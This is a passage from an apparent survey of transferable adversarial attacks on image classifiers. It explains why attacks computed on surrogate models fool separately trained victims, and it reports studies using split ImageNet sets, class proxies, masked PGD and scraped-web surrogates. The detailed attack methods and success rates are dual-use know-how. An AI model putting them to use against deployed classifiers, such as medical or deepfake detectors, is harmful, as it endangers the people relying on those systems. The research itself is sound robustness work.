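The attacks fooled the original network just as reliably, but they did not transfer, and another network trained on them learned nothing about the target classes. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs. He also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data, in which a network has to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones. A classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. As a result, a change of 0.01 per pixel could fool it on almost every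 test picture.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since removing transfer also removed what a new network could learn. The result also weakens the distillation objection, because a new network can't learn the original task from Nakkiran's examples, even though they record the original network's answers as faithfully as the standard ones do.

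The kind of example an attack tends to find therefore matters to an outsider. Crawford and colleagues measured this with four extra networks that differ from the attacked one only in random seed. They averaged the four networks' outputs, compared the result for a picture before and after the attack, and divided the difference by the typical difference between genuine pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks treat the altered picture as a member of the new class. A score near 0 means that their outputs barely change, which marks the example as a bug of the attacked network.

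With small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks were bugs. Beyond a certain budget, most attacks used features that the other networks recognised. Bugs were also easily undone by the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. When Crawford and colleagues applied these to adversarial examples made at 16/255, 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label, while standard PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. The score defines a data feature by its effect on other networks, so it can't independently prove that data features cause transfer. The test with random transformations gives some outside support.

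The budget may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the theory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which uses a budget of 4/255, compared the parts of the input to which different classifiers are sensitive. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers and clearly positive only between adversarially trained ones. If ordinary classifiers share fragile features, we would expect more overlap. At such a small budget, however, many of the weaknesses that an attack finds in an ordinary classifier may be bugs specific to that classifier.

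### A worked example with no shared samples or weights

The numbers in this example are invented, but the set-up resembles a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse. An input has 400 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A coordinate's mean is +0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, so a single coordinate gives almost no information about the class.

The ideal victim sums all the coordinates and outputs the sign of the total. For an input of class +1, the total has a mean of 400 × 0.1 = 40 and a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The victim is wrong only when the total falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

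Each coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature because its average agreement with the label is about 0.1, and an attacker allowed to shift it by 0.2 can lower that to −0.1.

The outsider collects n labelled inputs, none of which the victim has seen, multiplies each by its label and averages them. The average for each coordinate has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, so its sign is correct with probability

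p = Φ(0.1 × √n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To attack an input of class +1, the outsider shifts every coordinate by 0.2 in the direction opposite to the surrogate's sign. A correct sign lowers the victim's total by 0.2 and a wrong sign raises it by 0.2, so on average the total falls by

400 × 0.2 × (2p − 1) = 80 × (2p − 1)

With n = 100, p = Φ(1) = 0.841 and the total falls by 80 × 0.683 = 54.6. The new mean is 40 − 54.6 = −14.6, which is 0.73 standard deviations below zero, so the victim is now right only Φ(−0.73) = 23% of the time. The same steps give the other rows.

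| Outsider's samples (n) | Surrogate's own accuracy | Correct signs | Average fall in victim's total | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81% | 69% | 30.6 | 68% |
| 100 | 92% | 84% | 54.6 | 23% |
| 400 | 96% | 98% | 76.4 | 3.5% |

The surrogate's accuracy rises by only 15 percentage points from the first row to the last, while the attack goes from having a minor effect to succeeding almost every time.

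Suppose instead that the outsider's data come from a different source, and in half the coordinates the sign of the class mean is random with respect to the victim's data. More samples reduce the surrogate's random error but don't correct this mismatch. About 100 of these 200 signs are wrong for the victim, so the effects of the 200 coordinates roughly cancel. The other 200 coordinates can lower the total by at most 200 × 0.2 = 40, which brings its mean to zero and the victim's accuracy to 50%. Accuracy is 74% at n = 100 and 54% at n = 400, and it stays near 50% for larger n. The cancellation is rarely exact, so for a particular source the limit would typically lie between 44% and 56%.

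### When the data guarantee transfer, and when they don't

The outsider in the example needs only the average of each class, not a trained network. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried much the same attack on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. Without using a model, they computed the average picture of each digit and shifted every test picture a fixed distance in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. People could still read the digits, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

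| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved when such a shift must work. Write the model as f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ(x) again stands for the internal numbers and w for their weights. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the two classes' averages of φ(x). The theorem has two conditions. The weights w must point sufficiently along δ_φ: the cosine between them, Δ, must be much larger than the model's error rate. And the shift in the picture must move the internal numbers mainly along δ_φ too. If α measures the movement along δ_φ and β the movement sideways, the requirement is

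E(−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · E|β|

When Δ is 0.5, close to the measured value for the linear and quadratic models, the fraction equals 1. The movement towards the other class must then be at least half the gap between the class averages plus the amount of sideways movement. If both conditions hold, the shifted pictures fool the model with non-zero probability. The guarantee is modest, but every accurate quadratic classifier found for this task met the conditions, so any accurate linear and quadratic pair should share the weakness. The convolutional network failed the second condition and was also the hardest to fool.

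Tramèr and colleagues then constructed a case in which transfer fails. They altered two pixels in the centre of each digit so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't use them because neither pixel predicts the digit on its own. Before the alteration, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards both were still easy to attack, but in different ways. The usual perturbations fooled the linear model, changing the signs of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic model, and neither attack worked on the other model. The models had the same training data but used different parts of it. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural data set behaves this way.

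The training method can make models differ in a similar way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took pictures that contained only fragile features, extracted from a network trained on labels, and trained new networks on them without labels, using three methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar internal numbers to two altered copies of a picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. They then measured how much each network had learned by putting a linear classifier on top of it.

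Fragile features were much less useful under these methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, they gave 65% of the accuracy of full pictures under training with labels but only 14% with a diffusion model. Robust features gave 86% with the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning reached 43% with fragile features and 79% with robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

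That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence, because all the fragile features came from a network trained on labels. Contrastive networks may have fragile features that the extraction missed. The transfer result matters more to an outside attacker, who could have the right images and still build a poor surrogate by training it differently from the victim.

### Measuring how well two models line up

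Demontis and colleagues turned the question of what helps transfer into three quantities. Their starting point is that, for a small change, the victim's loss rises by roughly the change multiplied by the victim's gradient g. An attacker with a limit ε on the overall length of the change moves along the surrogate's gradient ĝ, which gives

rise in victim's loss ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · S · R

S = ‖g‖ is the size of the victim's gradient and reflects how easily the victim can be attacked at all. R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) is the *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient ĝ and the victim's gradient g. An attack that uses the victim's own gradient has R = 1, so R is the fraction of the white-box damage that a surrogate can achieve.

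In the worked example, R is 0.45 for n = 25, 0.71 for n = 100 and 0.89 for n = 400. If half the class means have random signs, R levels off at about 0.5 as n grows. Because the example's attack limits each coordinate instead of the overall length, the corresponding fraction is 2p − 1, or 0.38, 0.68 and 0.95 for the same values of n.

The remaining quantity, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples from the same distribution:

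V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the surrogate's loss, and the average is over training sets. If V is large, an attack may exploit a chance feature of one training set. In the worked example, that feature is the set of wrong signs, which shrinks as n grows.

Demontis and colleagues tested the quantities on handwritten 8s and 9s, training each victim on 5,900 pictures and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. Alignment correlated with the share of the white-box damage that the transferred attack achieved. Attacks transferred better from surrogates with low V, which were mostly the strongly regularised ones, whose training discourages complicated decision boundaries. Cutting the training set to a fifth made little difference to these surrogates. The results on Android malware were broadly similar.

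Random forests have no usable gradient, but attacks computed on other digit models fooled them easily, because a single tree might base its decision on whether one pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests place their thresholds between values that occur in the training data, so a pixel that is almost always black in one class gets a threshold close to black. That may be why the forests in Katzir and Elovici's experiment were so easy to fool. The forests held up much better on malware, where the attack altered only a few features.

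An outsider can estimate V by retraining the surrogate, but can't compute S or R, which need the victim's gradient. The victim's developer can compute both with little computation and without running an attack. The formula assumes the loss is approximately linear over the range of the change, which is reasonable for small changes and smooth models but less reasonable for deep networks at large perturbation budgets.

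### Superposition as a rival explanation

Recent work attributes the weakness to how networks store information. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal numbers. For example, ResNet-18 separates 1,000 ImageNet classes using the 512 numbers in its last internal layer. It can do this by giving the concepts directions that are not at right angles to each other, which is called *superposition*. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. These side effects are usually harmless, but an attacker can combine many of them.

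*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on an artificial task. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Every number in the input is evidence for a class, so the data contain no hidden fragile pattern, and the experimenters can recompute the correct answer after any change. The networks had to represent the classes with fewer internal values than classes. PGD attacks on these networks closely matched the best attack predicted from the arrangement of the class directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. When the network had as many internal values as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

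One experiment varied the structure of the training data and measured how often attacks transferred between networks that differed only in random seed. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred. The two networks had the same training distribution in every case, so high transfer also required enough structure in the data to push both networks towards one solution.

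The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four image sets, with five seeds each, and found that the overlaps between class directions were similar from seed to seed (correlations of 0.80 to 0.99). On CIFAR-10, these overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when the network represented the ten classes with two internal values (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it used ten (0.16). The two-value network was also only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the ten-value network. Strong weight decay restored the relationship in networks without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

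*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the paper's toy networks, more superposition generally made a model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not alter superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so their evidence there is indirect. A tool that breaks a network's activations into separate components did so more accurately for adversarially trained networks, as one would expect if those networks represented fewer overlapping concepts.

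They also reinterpret the mislabelled-picture experiment. On their reading, the small changes contain overlapping combinations of patterns that the first network uses, and the new network learns from those. This requires the new network to respond to the same combinations, so the two separately trained networks must store their concepts in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues' results suggest that structure in the training data causes this similarity.

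Both accounts therefore imply that attacks transfer more easily between models trained on similar data, but they differ on what would protect a victim model. If the fragile patterns are in the training images, a network with more capacity would still learn them. If superposition is the main cause, a victim with enough capacity to represent its concepts separately would be harder to fool, even for an attacker who has its exact training data.

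## Surrogates trained on images the victim never saw

If separately trained models share weaknesses because they learned the same fragile patterns, an attacker may be able to use different images of the same kinds of things instead of the victim's training images. Researchers can test this by splitting one public data set between attacker and victim, as Demontis and colleagues did with handwritten digits, but few studies do this.

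Two studies divided photographs between the attacker and the victim and varied what the two shared. One found that an attacker loses fairly little by using different photographs from the victim's. In the other, the effect of sharing photographs varied in size between data sets and in one case reversed.

### Ten shared labels and no shared pictures

Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues at Duke University ran the simpler experiment in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*. They grouped some of ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels, such as "robin" and "magpie", into broad classes such as "bird", "dog" and "boat", most with five narrow labels each. They made two sets of 15 broad classes, A and B. Ten broad classes appear in both sets, but with different narrow labels. The birds in A are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while those in B are house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees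 and water ouzels. The two sets therefore have no photographs or bird species in common.

On the ten shared classes, models trained on one set were about 94% to 97% accurate on that set and 81% to 88% accurate on the other. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the victim a DenseNet-121, so they could not have shared weights. As a benchmark, the researchers also attacked each victim using a ResNet-50 trained on the victim's own set.

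They used two kinds of targeted attack, both limited to perturbations of 16/255. The simpler one raises the surrogate's output score for the chosen wrong label in ten small steps, carrying part of each step's direction into the next. This output-layer attack transfers badly. Between a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, both trained on all of ImageNet, it made the victim choose a wrong label 44.7% of the time but the intended one only 3.0% of the time.

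The stronger attack works on the surrogate's intermediate layers. The attacker picks several layers and trains small side networks on them, one for each layer and class. Each side network takes the numbers that its layer produces for a picture and estimates the probability that the picture belongs to its class. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed. The attacker then looks for a change δ to the pixels, within the budget, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

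average over layers ℓ of [ p(t | f_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖ ] − γ · H(f(x + δ), t)

Here t is the target class, and f_ℓ(x) is the set of numbers at layer ℓ. The first term is the side network's estimate, so it rewards pictures that resemble the target class at that layer. The second rewards moving the layer's numbers away from their original values. H is the ordinary loss at the surrogate's output, which is small when the surrogate predicts the target label. The weights η and γ set how much the last two terms count. The researchers chose the five layers used in the experiment by attacking one of the attacker's own models from another, which required no contact with the victim.

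The attacker still changes only the pixels, unlike attacks that add perturbations directly to a model's activations, which mostly fail on separately trained networks. To see why the method helps, the researchers measured how much each attack raised the estimated probability of the target class at every layer of both models. The output-layer attack raised it only in the surrogate's last few layers and had very little effect inside the victim. The feature attack raised it through much of the depth of both models. Between the two ImageNet models, the feature attack increased the rate of wrong labels from 44.7% to 90.9% and the rate of intended labels from 3.0% to 57.9%.

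The table gives the results for the divided data. Each cell shows how often the victim predicted any wrong label, then how often it predicted the attacker's target.

| Surrogate's training set | Victim's training set | What they share | Output-layer attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | All pictures, all labels | 33.5% / 21.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
| A | B | No pictures, ten labels | 37.8% / 11.7% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
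| All of ImageNet | B | All the victim's pictures, under narrower labels | 16.4% / 3.3% | 48.8% / 36.3% |
| A | All of ImageNet | All the surrogate's pictures, under broader labels | 29.2% / 0.9% | 59.3% / 12.6% |

When the surrogate was trained on none of the victim's pictures, the feature attack's untargeted success rate fell by about 5 percentage points and its targeted success rate by 15. With the roles of A and B reversed, the drops were 6.5 and 22 points. In both cases, the attack kept more than 90% of its untargeted success and 70% to 80% of its targeted success.

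These gaps reflect more than whether the surrogate trained on the victim's pictures. The A surrogate also lacked five of B's labels and all of B's species, which makes the effect of not sharing pictures look larger. The choice of test pictures makes it look smaller. The researchers took them from the surrogate's validation set, so attacks from A on B used species that the victim had never trained on. They kept only pictures that both models had labelled correctly, but the victim was probably less sure of these and so easier to fool. That may be why the output-layer attack produced more wrong labels without shared pictures (37.8%) than with them (33.5%). The same happened with A and B swapped.

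### Differences in labels

More surprisingly, a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, which includes every picture in the victim's training set, hit the target only 36.3% of the time (third row of the table). The surrogate that had seen none of those pictures hit it 63.1% of the time. Dropping the output term from the feature attack raised the ImageNet surrogate's rate only to 45.5%, so matching the victim's labels helped this attacker more than matching its pictures. The researchers suggest that a model separating 1,000 narrow classes draws such different boundaries from one separating 15 broad ones that its output is no longer a useful guide.

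A mismatch in the other direction weakens the attack even more. A surrogate trained on 15 classes made a 1,000-class victim choose a wrong label 59.3% of the time, but the intended one only 12.6% of the time. The second figure is low partly because the scoring was strict. An attack aimed at "dog" counted only if the victim predicted one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class, although ImageNet has more than 100 breeds. The surrogate had probably also learned too few distinctions between classes to steer the victim precisely.

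Surrogates trained on a third set, with 20 broad classes, did better against the same victim, reaching 81.1% and 23.9%. The researchers attribute this to the larger subset. That may be right, but the third set also groups different narrow labels, and five extra classes seem a small change to cause a rise of more than 20 points.

A surrogate can be useful even when it shares no label with the victim. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, a 2021 follow-up, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues built 30 broad classes from ImageNet and gave 15 to the victim and the other 15 to the surrogate. The victim had a "snake" class, for example, while the surrogate had "lizard". The attacker feeds pictures of each surrogate class to the victim and records the answers. If the victim labels most lizards as snakes, the attacker uses "lizard" as the proxy for "snake" and targets it when running the feature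 attack on the surrogate.

The researchers attacked six victim architectures using two surrogates at once, again at 16/255. The table gives average results for some of the 21 pairs they tried. In the easier split, the attacker and the victim each had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. The harder split gave all the dogs to the attacker and all the cats to the victim.

| Victim's class (target) | Surrogate's class (proxy) | Split | Any wrong label | Target label |
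|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | Easier | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | Easier | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | Easier | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | Easier | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | Easier | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Large vehicle | Train | Harder | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| House cat | Spaniel | Harder | 59.7% | 22.5% |
| Fungus | Fruit | Harder | 51.7% | 5.6% |

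All these pairs had strong matches in the victim's answers, so a strong match does not guarantee a successful attack. The starting picture also mattered. Attacks from "lizard" to "snake" succeeded 84% of the time on pictures of monkeys and 32% of the time on pictures of clothing.

Matching the classes takes a few harmless queries to the victim, so this is not quite a no-box attack. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that an attentive attacker could often guess the matches, since most are intuitive. They found that the pattern of matches was nearly the same for different victim architectures, so it seems to come mainly from the two data sets. An attacker with images labeled with the victim's classes could therefore estimate it on a stand-in victim. Guessed pairs would probably be worse on average than the ones tested, though, because the researchers chose theirs using a real victim's outputs.

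They also used ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on Places365, a separate collection of scene photographs. The targets were 20 hand-picked classes, eight of which had an equivalent in ImageNet. The attack made the victims choose a wrong label at least 75% of the time for every pair. Targeted success ranged from 6.6% (hot springs, with geysers as the proxy) to 80.8% (shoe shops, a class in both collections). It was 59.5% for campsites, with mountain tents as the proxy.

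### Varying pictures and labels separately

In the A and B sets, pictures and labels changed together. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied them one at a time. In its example, a hospital uses a private model to judge pain from patients' faces. A patient seeking drugs could collect pictures of faces, but wouldn't know which pictures the hospital trained the model on or how it divides pain into categories. The attacker cannot query the victim and gets only one attempt, because a failure would alert the defender.

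The researchers trained each model on half of a data set's classes and half of its training pictures, to keep the amount of training data the same at every level of overlap. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the surrogate and the victim each learned 50. The researchers chose at random how many of these classes the two models shared, and then what percentage of the pictures in the shared classes both models saw: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. At 0%, the two models learned the shared classes from entirely different pictures.

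The surrogate and victim always had the same architecture, which favours the attacker. The researchers used untargeted PGD with ε = 0.3 and up to 1,000 steps, and measured the drop in the victim's accuracy on the classes that both models knew. For each combination, they trained new models five times, each time with a new random choice of classes and pictures, and averaged the results.

The researchers summarised each grid of averages with correlations. A correlation near 1 means that success rises consistently with the overlap, and one near −1 means that it falls consistently, but neither shows by how much. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Mini-ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 100 classes. The second column gives the approximate size of each full data set before they divided it.

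| Data set | Pictures per class | Correlation with shared pictures | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 600 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 600 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7,000 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | −0.43 | 0.66 |

On the two data sets with 100 classes, attacks worked consistently better when the attacker had more of the victim's pictures. The correlation was weak on Fashion-MNIST (0.32) and negative on CIFAR-10 (−0.43), where attacks worked better with no shared pictures than with all of them. Richards and colleagues say they can't explain the pattern. With around 25 averages in a grid, a correlation of 0.32 could arise by chance, and −0.43 is only just distinguishable from zero.

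The number of pictures per class may account for some of the difference, although the researchers did not test this. A surrogate trained on thousands of pictures per class can learn much of what is typical of the class from its own sample, so training on the victim's sample adds little. With a few hundred, each sample has more quirks, and a surrogate trained on the victim's sample learns the same quirks as the victim. The outsider's wrong signs in the earlier worked example behave the same way.

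### Variance, and an attack that reduces it

An attacker with one attempt has to consider how much results vary, as well as the average. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 35 points on average, and the attacker needs a drop of at least 25. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the attack will almost certainly achieve that, but with 15 it will fall short about a quarter of the time. Richards and colleagues conclude that a careful attacker has to plan for the low end of the range.

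Some of this variance probably has little to do with transfer. The researchers measured success only on the shared classes, and some classes are easier to attack than others. An average over two randomly chosen classes will vary more than an average over 50, and if classes differed independently, its standard deviation would be five times as large, since √(50/2) = 5. An attacker who cares about only one or two classes would face this uncertainty anyway.

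PGD can also cause transfer to fail. It increases the surrogate's loss in whatever way is easiest, often by pushing the image towards a closely related class. If the surrogate's classes include two similar dog breeds, PGD can easily make it mistake one for the other, but this may have no effect on a victim whose classes include only one of them.

Richards and colleagues designed a *masked* version of PGD for attackers who are unsure which labels the victim uses. At each step, the attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's output scores and works out the best change to the image without them. It repeats this 100 times with different selections, then uses the average of the 100 changes. This amounts to attacking many versions of the surrogate, each with some labels missing. No single class can dominate the result, so the attack tends to find changes that lead away from the right answer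 whichever other classes exist.

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the masked attack nearly removed the effect of the number of shared classes, and its success rose smoothly with the proportion of shared images. A single run on full ImageNet showed the same general trend with more noise. The masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours.

The researchers propose that a defender run the masked attack once, on models whose training sets share few classes and no pictures, and treat the result as a lower bound on what an outsider could achieve. This is a sensible way to test a model without trying every possible attacker. But the result is only an estimate of that bound, because the simulated attacker's pictures come from the same collection as the defender's. A real outsider with worse data might do less well, and one with a stronger attack might do better.

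### Adversarial training when the attacker has other data

Richards and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence, repeating their grid on Mini-ImageNet with both the surrogate and the victim hardened this way. Under attack, the hardened victims were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. The gap widened as the two models shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55) but hardly depended on how many images they shared (0.01). It was smallest when the models had all their classes and images in common, which is how researchers usually evaluate the defence.

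Richards and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can overfit to the classes and data that the defender has, but two other explanations are at least as plausible. First, they report that hardened victims generally lost fewer points of accuracy to attacks than ordinary ones did. A hardened victim that lost less but still ended up less accurate must have started lower, so much of the harm may be the loss of accuracy on clean pictures that hardening ordinarily causes. Second, the attacker's surrogate was also hardened, and Awad and colleagues found that attacks made with hardened surrogates transfer better to both hardened and ordinary victims. Because the surrogate and the victim were hardened together, it is hard to tell how much the victim's own hardening hurt it.

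Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, hardened only the victims. They trained 240 models on three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, using ordinary training and nine kinds of adversarial training. In 20.5% of their comparisons, hardening made the victim easier to attack. Most of these failures were minor, since in 73% of them the attack had succeeded less than 20% of the time before hardening. On average, the failures raised the attack's success rate by a relative 36%, for example from 10% to 13.6%.

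Marchiori and colleagues report that failures concentrate where attacker and victim differ in several ways at once. Their breakdown gives each situation's share of all failures, but some situations contain many more pairs of models than others, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a higher failure rate. Pairs with different architectures make up two thirds of all pairs but account for 81% of the failures. Pairs whose pictures come from different sources make up half of all pairs and account for 48%. In these tests, hardening backfired more often when the architectures differed, and about equally often whether or not the attacker's pictures came from the victim's source.

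Hardening can also fail to protect a model on new kinds of pictures. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested detectors of manipulated faces, trained on one data set, against attacks using pictures from that set and from another. On the original data set, hardening with FGSM examples cut the success of attacks computed on a different architecture from 68.7% to 37.1%. On the other data set, it raised the success of attacks computed on the same architecture from 53% to 66.1%, while some other kinds of hardening lowered it slightly from 53%.

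This is weaker evidence than it looks about attackers who lack the victim's training data, because the surrogates and victims were trained on the same data and only the attacked pictures were new. The success figures also include pictures the detector would have mislabelled without an attack, and the detectors were much less reliable on the second data set. The result still matters to developers, because attackers choose which pictures to alter and may well choose ones unlike the training set.

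### Why the two studies disagree

The split-ImageNet experiment found that shared pictures help the attacker. Richards and colleagues found that the effect depends on the data set, but their clearest positive results, on Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, agree with the split-ImageNet figures.

The researchers' definitions of success explain part of the remaining difference. An untargeted attack can use almost any direction that leads away from the right label, and a surrogate can find one with little information about the victim's other classes. A targeted attack has to make the victim output the attacker's chosen label, so it depends more on the details of what the victim learned. In the split-ImageNet results, losing the shared pictures reduced targeted success by two to four times as many percentage points as untargeted success. Richards and colleagues measured only untargeted success, where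 the effect of shared pictures is smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

The strength of the attack matters too. The split-ImageNet experiment also produced a reversal with the output-layer attack, where shared pictures went with fewer wrong labels. Sharing increased untargeted success only with the feature attack. PGD also works on the output layer, so a weak or reversed relationship on some data sets is less surprising. Richards and colleagues found that adding momentum to PGD made little difference, but they did not try an attack on intermediate features, which made by far the largest difference in the other study.

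The budgets are also hard to compare. On pixels between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.3 is nearly five times 16/255, and changes that large should make nearly every attack succeed. Yet one of the better results on Mini-ImageNet was a drop of only 35 points. Training scripts often rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, and 0.3 on the usual rescaled values would be about 0.07 on the original scale, close to 16/255. That would fit the modest drops better. If the budget really was 0.3, the attack was surprisingly weak, and its failures are weak evidence of how much the models had in common.

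The drop in accuracy also can't exceed the victim's accuracy on clean pictures, so a victim that starts at 60% can lose at most 60 points, however good the attack. Each model in the study trained on only half the data, so its clean accuracy was probably lower than usual. The split-ImageNet experiment avoided this problem by attacking only pictures that both models had labelled correctly.

### Two halves of one collection

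Neither study shows what happens when the attacker's images come from a different source. Two random halves of CIFAR-100 share a distribution, so any faint patterns left by the collection process appear in both. An attacker who collects images independently may miss these patterns or learn different ones.

Experiments that split one data set between the attacker and the victim test only the errors that come from a small sample, not the mismatch between sources that limited the outsider in the worked example. The attacker's success in these experiments is therefore good evidence that the attack does not need the victim's exact pictures, but much weaker evidence that pictures from another source would work as well.

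The A and B sets go a little further than a random split, because the two sides had different species and different kinds of boat. But both sets came from the same collection, which used the same methods to find and label photographs. The attack from ImageNet to Places365 does cross between two collections, but it has no comparison surrogate trained on Places365, so it can't show how much the change of source reduced the attack's success. It also covers only 20 classes, which the researchers chose because they matched well. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) removed some of the similarity between the two sides by gathering their pictures from different search engines, Bing and Google.

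## Surrogates trained on images collected from the web

An outside attacker who needs images to train a surrogate will probably use an image search engine. The results depend on who uploaded the images, how well the captions fit and how the engine ranks them, so the attacker's data may come from a different distribution than the victim's, and not just be a different sample from the same one. Two research groups have tested surrogates trained this way, and many of their attacks worked. Neither group isolated how much the change of source reduced the attacks' success.

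### Shared data in published tests

Inkawhich and colleagues argued in 2021 that transfer studies implicitly assume the attacker trained on the victim's exact data set, and that this had probably made transfer look easier than it is. Jalwana and colleagues later checked 18 published attacks for overlap between the surrogate's and the victim's training data and labels.

| Data sets used in the tests | Number of attacks | Example | Overlapping training data | Overlapping labels |
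|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 11 | I-FGSM | Yes | Yes |
| ImageNet plus MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | DeepFool | Yes | Yes |
| Two collections of celebrity faces | 1 | SemanticAdv | Yes | Yes |
| MNIST, ImageNet and YouTube images | 1 | L-BFGS | No | Yes |
| MNIST and German traffic signs | 1 | Practical black-box attack | No | Yes |

The 2013 paper that first described adversarial examples introduced the L-BFGS attack and used a stricter test than most later researchers did. Training the surrogate and target on the same data may matter little, though, when the aim is only to compare attacks.

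### Scraped photographs against ImageNet models

To test an attacker who lacks the victim's data, Jalwana and colleagues wrote a program that downloaded about 2 million pictures for the 1,000 ImageNet labels from services such as Flickr and Google. For their surrogates, they chose 25 classes, looked through the pictures and removed about a quarter as irrelevant, which left roughly 1,000 training pictures per class. The largest surrogates learned from about 25,000 pictures, compared with about 1.28 million for the ImageNet victims. Smaller surrogates learned the first 14 classes on the list, or only two (one class against everything else). The paper's text gives the largest number of classes as 25, but its main results tables list 24.

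The attack uses a *perturbation generator*, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation. During training, the researchers add its output to scraped pictures, feed the results to the surrogates and adjust the generator to increase the surrogates' mistakes. The trained generator produces *universal* perturbations, which are meant to work on any picture, so the attacker can prepare them in advance. A generator trained on one fixed noise input learned a single perturbation, which lowered the victims' accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. Training on constantly changing noise increased the drop to 20.5 points. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that the single perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates.

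The victims were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2, all pretrained on ImageNet. No surrogate had the same architecture as a victim, so none could share its weights. The table gives the average drop in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points, for three groups of surrogates attacked together. The surrogates in the last column were also pretrained ImageNet models.

| Surrogates | Scraped pictures, 14 classes | Scraped pictures, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
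|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

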